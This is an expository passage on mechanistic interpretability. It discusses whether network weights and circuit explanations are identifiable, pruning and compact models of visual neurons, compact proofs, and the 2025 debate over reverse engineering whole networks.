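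In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of small networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Their method doesn't work for networks with pooling layers, such as InceptionV1, and adding noise to the outputs also makes it fail. When it works, it produces a nearly perfect copy, but the person using it may have no idea what any of the neurons respond to.

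Even perfect data can't determine the weights completely. Take a network with one input x and one hidden neuron:

3·ReLU(2x − 1) = 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2)

On both sides, the output is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises by 6 for each unit of x. The right-hand side doubles the neuron's incoming weight and bias, which doubles its activation, and halves its outgoing weight to compensate. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the output unchanged.

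The size of an activation therefore has no meaning on its own. The edge filter in the first section gave 1.7 for a strong edge, but it could just as well give 3.4 if the next layer's weights for it were half as large. To compare two complete networks, a researcher first has to pair up their neurons and adjust the scales. A single replacement neuron has to match the original neuron's scale, because the next layer's weights are already set for activations of that size.

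Some networks allow further changes. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything (*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, 2021). In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Grillo and Montúfar proved that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two elements, reordering and rescaling are the only possible changes for a whole region of weight settings. But they also constructed settings that allow other changes even though no neuron is superfluous. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that nobody yet has a general description of these other changes for networks with more than one hidden layer.

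In the favourable region, a rebuild with the same architecture that matches the original's output on *every* input must have the same intermediate steps, apart from order and scale. This is the best case for judging a rebuild by its outputs, but it rarely applies. Fifty thousand photographs are a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a network built from descriptions or transcoders usually has a different architecture.

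### Many explanations for one network

Even if someone knows every weight, there may be several ways to explain the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics for cases where the data don't single out one answer. Their argument has these steps:

1. A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a statement of which neurons carry out each step.
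2. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests. For example, the chosen neurons should reproduce the outputs without the rest of the network, and their activations should fit the steps of the algorithm. Or, if someone changes a step in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the neurons, both should give the same output.
3. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons.
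4. In networks small enough for an exhaustive search, many incompatible explanations pass these tests perfectly.
5. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

The evidence for step 4 comes from networks that compute simple logical functions. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the same function as networks A and B. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from just two algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to locate them in the network. They found 159 that passed the intervention test perfectly.

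As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

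These counts probably overstate how many truly different explanations there are. A circuit that still works after losing a connection is counted twice, with and without that connection, although the two explanations may differ only in whether they include an idle part. Treating every activation as "on" or "off" also creates ambiguity. The first neuron in network A has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. The output of network A fits only the OR reading, but in a network with more neurons both readings could fit. Describing the neuron as counting the inputs that are on is better than either reading, because it predicts all four values.

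It is unclear how far the result extends to vision networks. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks, but fewer when they trained a network on more functions at once, up to about four. InceptionV1 is far larger than these networks, and its task is also far more demanding. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models might not have the problem, but say that anyone who believes this has to show why it would disappear.

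### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply, also made about the features of sparse autoencoders, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer claim that a successful rebuild shows how the original network works.

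Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a single correct explanation, which consists of the network's own computations on what it has learned to represent. Méloux and colleagues could accept this, since they object that the usual tests don't find it. They suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation has to account for every state of the network and include a causal reason for each part it leaves out. These rules would expose many of the circuits that work only with the rest of the network removed.

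Interventions also have to test specific predictions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that removing a part can show that it matters without showing what it does. Suppose the second hidden neuron is fixed at zero in networks A and B. The output changes for exactly one of the four inputs in each network, so the neuron seems equally important in both. But in A the output for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 2, while in B the output for (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0. A researcher who had worked out each account's predictions in advance could tell which account was right. In larger networks, other parts can partly compensate for a removed part, as researchers have seen in language models, so the result reflects both the removal and the compensation.

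Unusual inputs can expose a replacement that relies on a shortcut. Olah trained transcoders, the small imitation networks from the previous section, to copy a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. In one version, the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized this one input and produced the correct output for it, although the original layer has no such feature.

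Suppose this feature has an activity of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that number to the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how they change when its inputs change slightly. This removed the memorized feature in his example. He describes the work as very preliminary, and doesn't expect or want a perfect match in real networks, because superposition adds small effects that an explanation should leave out.

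Neither small changes nor unusual inputs can separate the two formulas for the boundary detector, which agree everywhere. Only their intermediate steps differ.

A final suggestion is to choose the simplest explanation. Gauderis and colleagues would first discard every explanation that doesn't meet the limit ε for each part, and then pick the shortest of the rest. The order matters, because a preference for simplicity can lead to the wrong mechanism. Olah's transcoder memorized the repeated input because training rewarded it for using fewer active features, and memorizing took one instead of three. The skipped middle steps that Lange described are a similar failure, which *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in small logical networks. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation,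 and in their experiments choosing the simplest still left more than one explanation.

### Tests for a rebuild

No single test is enough, but each one can exclude a particular way of getting a good result without a correct account of the network:

| Test | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Compare the outputs with the original's, including its mistakes | A good classifier that doesn't imitate this network |
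| Use images for which the rebuilt part matters | A part that does no better than a constant |
| Run all the rebuilt parts together, without error terms | Errors that build up, or an unexplained remainder that does the work |
| Compare the intermediate activations, allowing for order and scale | A different algorithm with the same outputs |
| Try unusual images and small changes to ordinary ones | Memorized answers and agreement limited to the test set |
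| Make the same change inside both networks | Parts with the wrong role or the wrong connections |
| Alter a description and run the rebuild again | Labels that play no part in the calculation |
| Have a person predict the effect of a new change from the descriptions alone | An exact copy that nobody understands |

A copy of the original weights would pass the first six tests perfectly, but the seventh wouldn't apply because the copy contains no descriptions to alter. The rule-based systems that replaced the last layers of VGG16 would fail this test. The last test is the only one that requires human understanding. It is most informative when two accounts of the network predict different results and the researcher writes down both predictions before making the change.

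## Whether a network has a short and accurate description

A description useful for rebuilding a network has to be much shorter than the list of weights, and a network built from it has to behave like the original. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, "It recognizes objects in photographs" is short, and the full list of weights is accurate. Nobody knows whether a large vision network has a description that meets both requirements, and better methods can't find one if it doesn't exist.

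### The argument that there is no such description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that there is none. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects. Students understand those lines, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Their argument has these steps:

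1. As far as anyone knows, people need a compact description of a system to understand it.
2. How compact a description can be depends on the task. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. For Go, nobody has found a short list of rules, and after any small number of rules the remaining ones still matter a lot.
3. Recognizing objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive this from a general principle.
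4. A network that performs well has taken in many such facts during training and stored them in its weights.
5. A much shorter description has to leave facts out, so a network built from it would perform worse.

As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which would fill 2,000 pages at 50 to a page. They stress that even the compressed networks make no sense to a human reader.

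The first step is the easiest to dispute. A dictionary is long, but anyone who knows how the entries work can look up a word. In the same way, a network might have a few general rules and a long table of details. The curve circuit, for example, uses one rule for many angles. Superposition makes this less likely for the rest of the network, because it mixes the table's entries together. The third step also fits people better than image classifiers. A classifier only has to distinguish balloons from the other 999 ImageNet categories, so it doesn't need most of what people know about balloons.

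Some neuroscientists hope for a description like the physics of gases, which predicts a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all traces of their past, while each neuron may be unique and keep traces of everything it has learned. The comparison does work for some artificial networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an example with 5,000 neurons whose connections follow such a simple pattern that six numbers capture their joint activity at any moment, although this network, unlike an image classifier, is linear.

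Lillicrap and Kording would rather explain the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. These fit into a few equations and help engineers design other networks. This is a good explanation of where a network came from, but not of what any neuron does. It isn't a short description of the weights either, because reproducing them also requires the training data. A million colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 150 billion numbers, while InceptionV1 has 6.8 million weights.

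Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful image classifier without training it. The handwritten curve detectors of 2021 were a small step in that direction.

### A system with a short description that the methods missed

Jonas and Kording (2017) had already tested whether standard neuroscience methods would find a short description when one exists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied these methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers had previously photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

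Electrical engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then, for example, adds two stored numbers and saves the result. The adder consists of smaller adders, those consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods would lead towards this account:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
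| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game; they form simple parts such as adders |
| Plot each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few had strong tuning curves | None of the five examples shown is directly related to that brightness |
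| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some correct links, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Split all activity into a few components | Some components followed the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

Vision researchers use methods closely related to several of these, including ablation, tuning curves and the factorization that Colin and colleagues used to find directions. The study therefore shows that having every weight and every activation is not enough, and that ablating a part can suggest a role it doesn't have.

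Vision researchers can avoid some of these mistakes. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. The curve study took a similar approach, testing a neuron with drawings that differed in one property. Its tuning curves also measured responses to inputs the researchers controlled, while the chip's were based on pixels the chip itself had produced. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's bed neuron, the network got worse at recognizing bedrooms, which matches what the neuron responds to, whereas the label "Donkey Kong transistor" has no second piece of evidence like this.

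The study also weakens one argument for the pessimistic view. The chip has a short and accurate description that the methods failed to find, so low scores for today's descriptions of neurons don't show that no better ones exist. But engineers designed the chip in separate modules so that they could understand it, whereas networks aren't trained to be understandable.

### How small a working part can be

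More direct evidence comes from making networks smaller. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for the smallest part of a network that still produces one neuron's activations. They removed kernels, which are the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to one channel in the next layer. Their preferred score for a kernel is the average of

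| a · ∂f/∂a |

where a is an activation that the kernel produces and f is the activation of the target neuron. A kernel that produces an activation of 2, where each extra unit would raise the target by 0.5, scores 1. One that produces 3 at a rate of 0.1 scores only 0.3, so it goes first. The remaining weights keep their original values, which means the circuit was in the network all along.

Neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels, but 13 of them were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the originals on 2,000 photographs. The diagram of these 13 suggests that the neuron mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its feature visualization looks far more complicated. Other neurons need many more kernels. Hamblin and colleagues tested all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to favour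 few connections. With half of the kernels, every neuron's activations still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. With less than about a fifth, some neurons' activations stayed close to the originals while others quickly diverged.

The method can also separate the roles of a polysemantic neuron. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to terriers and to metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues found one circuit that preserved its response to terriers and another that preserved its response to cylinders. The two circuits shared their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. When they split the same images at random instead, the resulting circuits were largely the same.

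In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extended this work to the 1,000 output neurons of AlexNet, one for each category. They scored how well each circuit could take over its output neuron's function. A median of 5.0 per cent of the connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the complete network's score, and the score peaked at 188 per cent with 13.3 per cent of the connections.

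A circuit that scores almost twice as high as the original network does not imitate it closely. Andrade and colleagues suspect that the complete network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between categories, and that pruning removes some of that inhibition. If so, the pruned circuit leaves out part of what the original computes. Even 5 per cent of the weights is still a lot. AlexNet has about 60 million, so 5 per cent would be 3 million weights for one category out of 1,000.

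Neuroscientists have achieved much greater compression with models of single neurons in the monkey brain. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, reduced a model of area V4 from 60 million numbers to about 12,000 per neuron with comparable accuracy. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes the steps:

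1. They trained a large model on the responses of V4 neurons in three monkeys to about 78,000 images.
2. They had it predict the responses to 12 million more photographs.
3. For each neuron, they trained a network with five layers of 100 filters to imitate these predictions.
4. They removed filters that contributed little and retrained the network, until its accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent.

The finished models had a median of 164 filters. They explained 55 per cent of the variation in a typical neuron's responses, after correction for noise, compared with 60 per cent for the large model and 45 per cent for one based on ResNet-50. Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models by showing the animals images synthesized to activate a particular model. These images activated the real neuron about 2.5 times as strongly as random photographs did.

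When Cowley and colleagues trained a small network directly on the recordings, it explained only 11 per cent. They needed the large model to find the small one, so a network may need many weights to learn a function that far fewer can compute. This counts against the fifth step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument, at least for single neurons. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, had similar success with mouse V1. Their models had only two convolutional layers and predicted over 70 per cent of the variation in responses.

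A visual area contains far more neurons than anyone could describe one by one, but the descriptions can overlap. Cowley and colleagues built a model in which all the V4 neurons share the first three layers, and its accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters per shared layer.

### Why a small circuit still needs explaining

Twelve thousand numbers are easier to study than 60 million, but they are still only numbers. Cowley and colleagues had to do further work to explain one compact model, which responds to small dots. They removed filters from its third layer and found that only about ten of the 54 mattered for the size of the dot. They then examined the six most important:

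- Four filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, one corner each. For a small dot, their responses overlap in one place and add up to a strong signal. For a large dot, they are too far apart to overlap.
- Two filters respond to long edges and suppress the signal. A large dot has such edges, but a small one doesn't.

This explains why the model responds most strongly to small dots, and someone could use it to write a new dot detector. Pruning the network made the explanation much easier to find, but the pruned network alone did not provide it.

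The number of connections is also a poor measure of how long an explanation has to be. A short program was enough to specify the 50,000 weights of the handwritten curve circuit. If a circuit has 500 weights with no pattern, each one has to be listed separately, so deleting the rest of the network and keeping those 500 only copies them and doesn't explain them.

Pruning can also hide rare cases. A correlation over 2,000 photographs depends mostly on what is common in them. If a connection matters for only one photograph in 10,000, the sample probably contains no such photograph, and the program will delete the connection as useless.

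### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Compact proofs measure how much computation an explanation of a network saves. Researchers use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy can't be lower than a certain value, instead of testing the network on samples. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher minimum, a shorter calculation, or both.

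The edge filter from the first section (weights of −1, 0 and +1 from left to right, bias −0.5) shows how this works. If every pixel in the right column is at least 0.3 brighter than the left pixel in its row, the total is at least 3 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the filter responds. This one calculation covers every such patch, and there are far too many to check one at a time.

Suppose each of the nine weights differs from this pattern by up to 0.05 in a random direction. A proof that uses only the pattern has to assume that all nine errors lower the total, by as much as 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The guaranteed total then falls to −0.05, so the proof fails. Random errors would mostly cancel and typically add up to 0.15 or less. But a proof that used the exact errors would have to list every weight, so the explanation would be no shorter than the weights themselves.

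Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the method on small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of several numbers. These networks resemble language models and don't process images. The researchers found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs shorter, and they could grade how faithful an explanation was by the strength of the guarantee. The main obstacle was patternless errors like those in the filter, which accumulate through the calculation. The researchers suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees for the worst case. They also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

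With compact proofs, whether a network has a short and accurate description becomes a matter of degree, because a longer explanation can guarantee higher accuracy. A network might have a one-page explanation that guarantees 60 per cent accuracy and a hundred-page one that guarantees 90 per cent. But the guarantee only covers how often the network is correct, and a faithful rebuild also has to reproduce its mistakes.

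Running a network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet gives its exact accuracy on them within minutes, so proving that accuracy another way would save little computation. A proof covering all possible photographs would save far more, but nobody can define mathematically which photographs show a cat. Proving that a rebuilt network agrees with the original would avoid this problem, because it requires no definition of a cat.

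### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

Since 2025, researchers have argued openly about whether to keep trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They mostly have large language models in mind, but some of their arguments apply to any network. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) say it may be impossible to reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation a person can grasp, which they think must be under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a paragraph existed, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller.

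The V4 models show that a large model can be much bigger than necessary. But a paragraph is an unreasonable limit for an explanation. A course on processor design doesn't fit into a kilobyte either, and students still learn from it how the chip works. Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger argument is that much of a model's complexity handles rare cases that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation leaves these out first. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and using them to detect and change a model's behaviour. That may be useful, but it gives up on explaining the model well enough to rebuild it.

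In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that his team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems, and uses measurable test tasks to check its progress. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead", because the technical and practical barriers are too high to overcome before companies deploy much more powerful systems. This is mainly a judgement about time, so someone could agree with it and still believe that short descriptions exist.

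Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025. He admits that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, but he thinks the field can measure its progress by moving to stricter tests over time. One test he favours replaces activations with predictions from their explanations and checks whether the model gets worse, much like the test behind the ablation scores for ResNet-50.

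His main evidence is that explanations of language models have become simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they trained new models with few connections, while the 2022 team studied an existing one. Their result shows that some behaviours don't need a complicated circuit, but the circuits in ordinary models may still lack a simple description. Gao expects that the method can be extended to ordinary models.

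A commenter on the post objects that AI systems take in more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't fully solve this, because something elsewhere in the network could still make the answer wrong. A computer can store the details of a rebuilt network so that no person has to remember them all, but someone still has to rule out errors caused by the parts they didn't look up.

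Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether a network could have a good explanation for each of many small sets of inputs but none for all of them together. Such partial explanations might look like the separate circuits for terriers and metal cylinders. Rebuilding a network from them would also require a rule for choosing which explanation applies to a new photograph, and that rule might be as hard to describe as the network itself.
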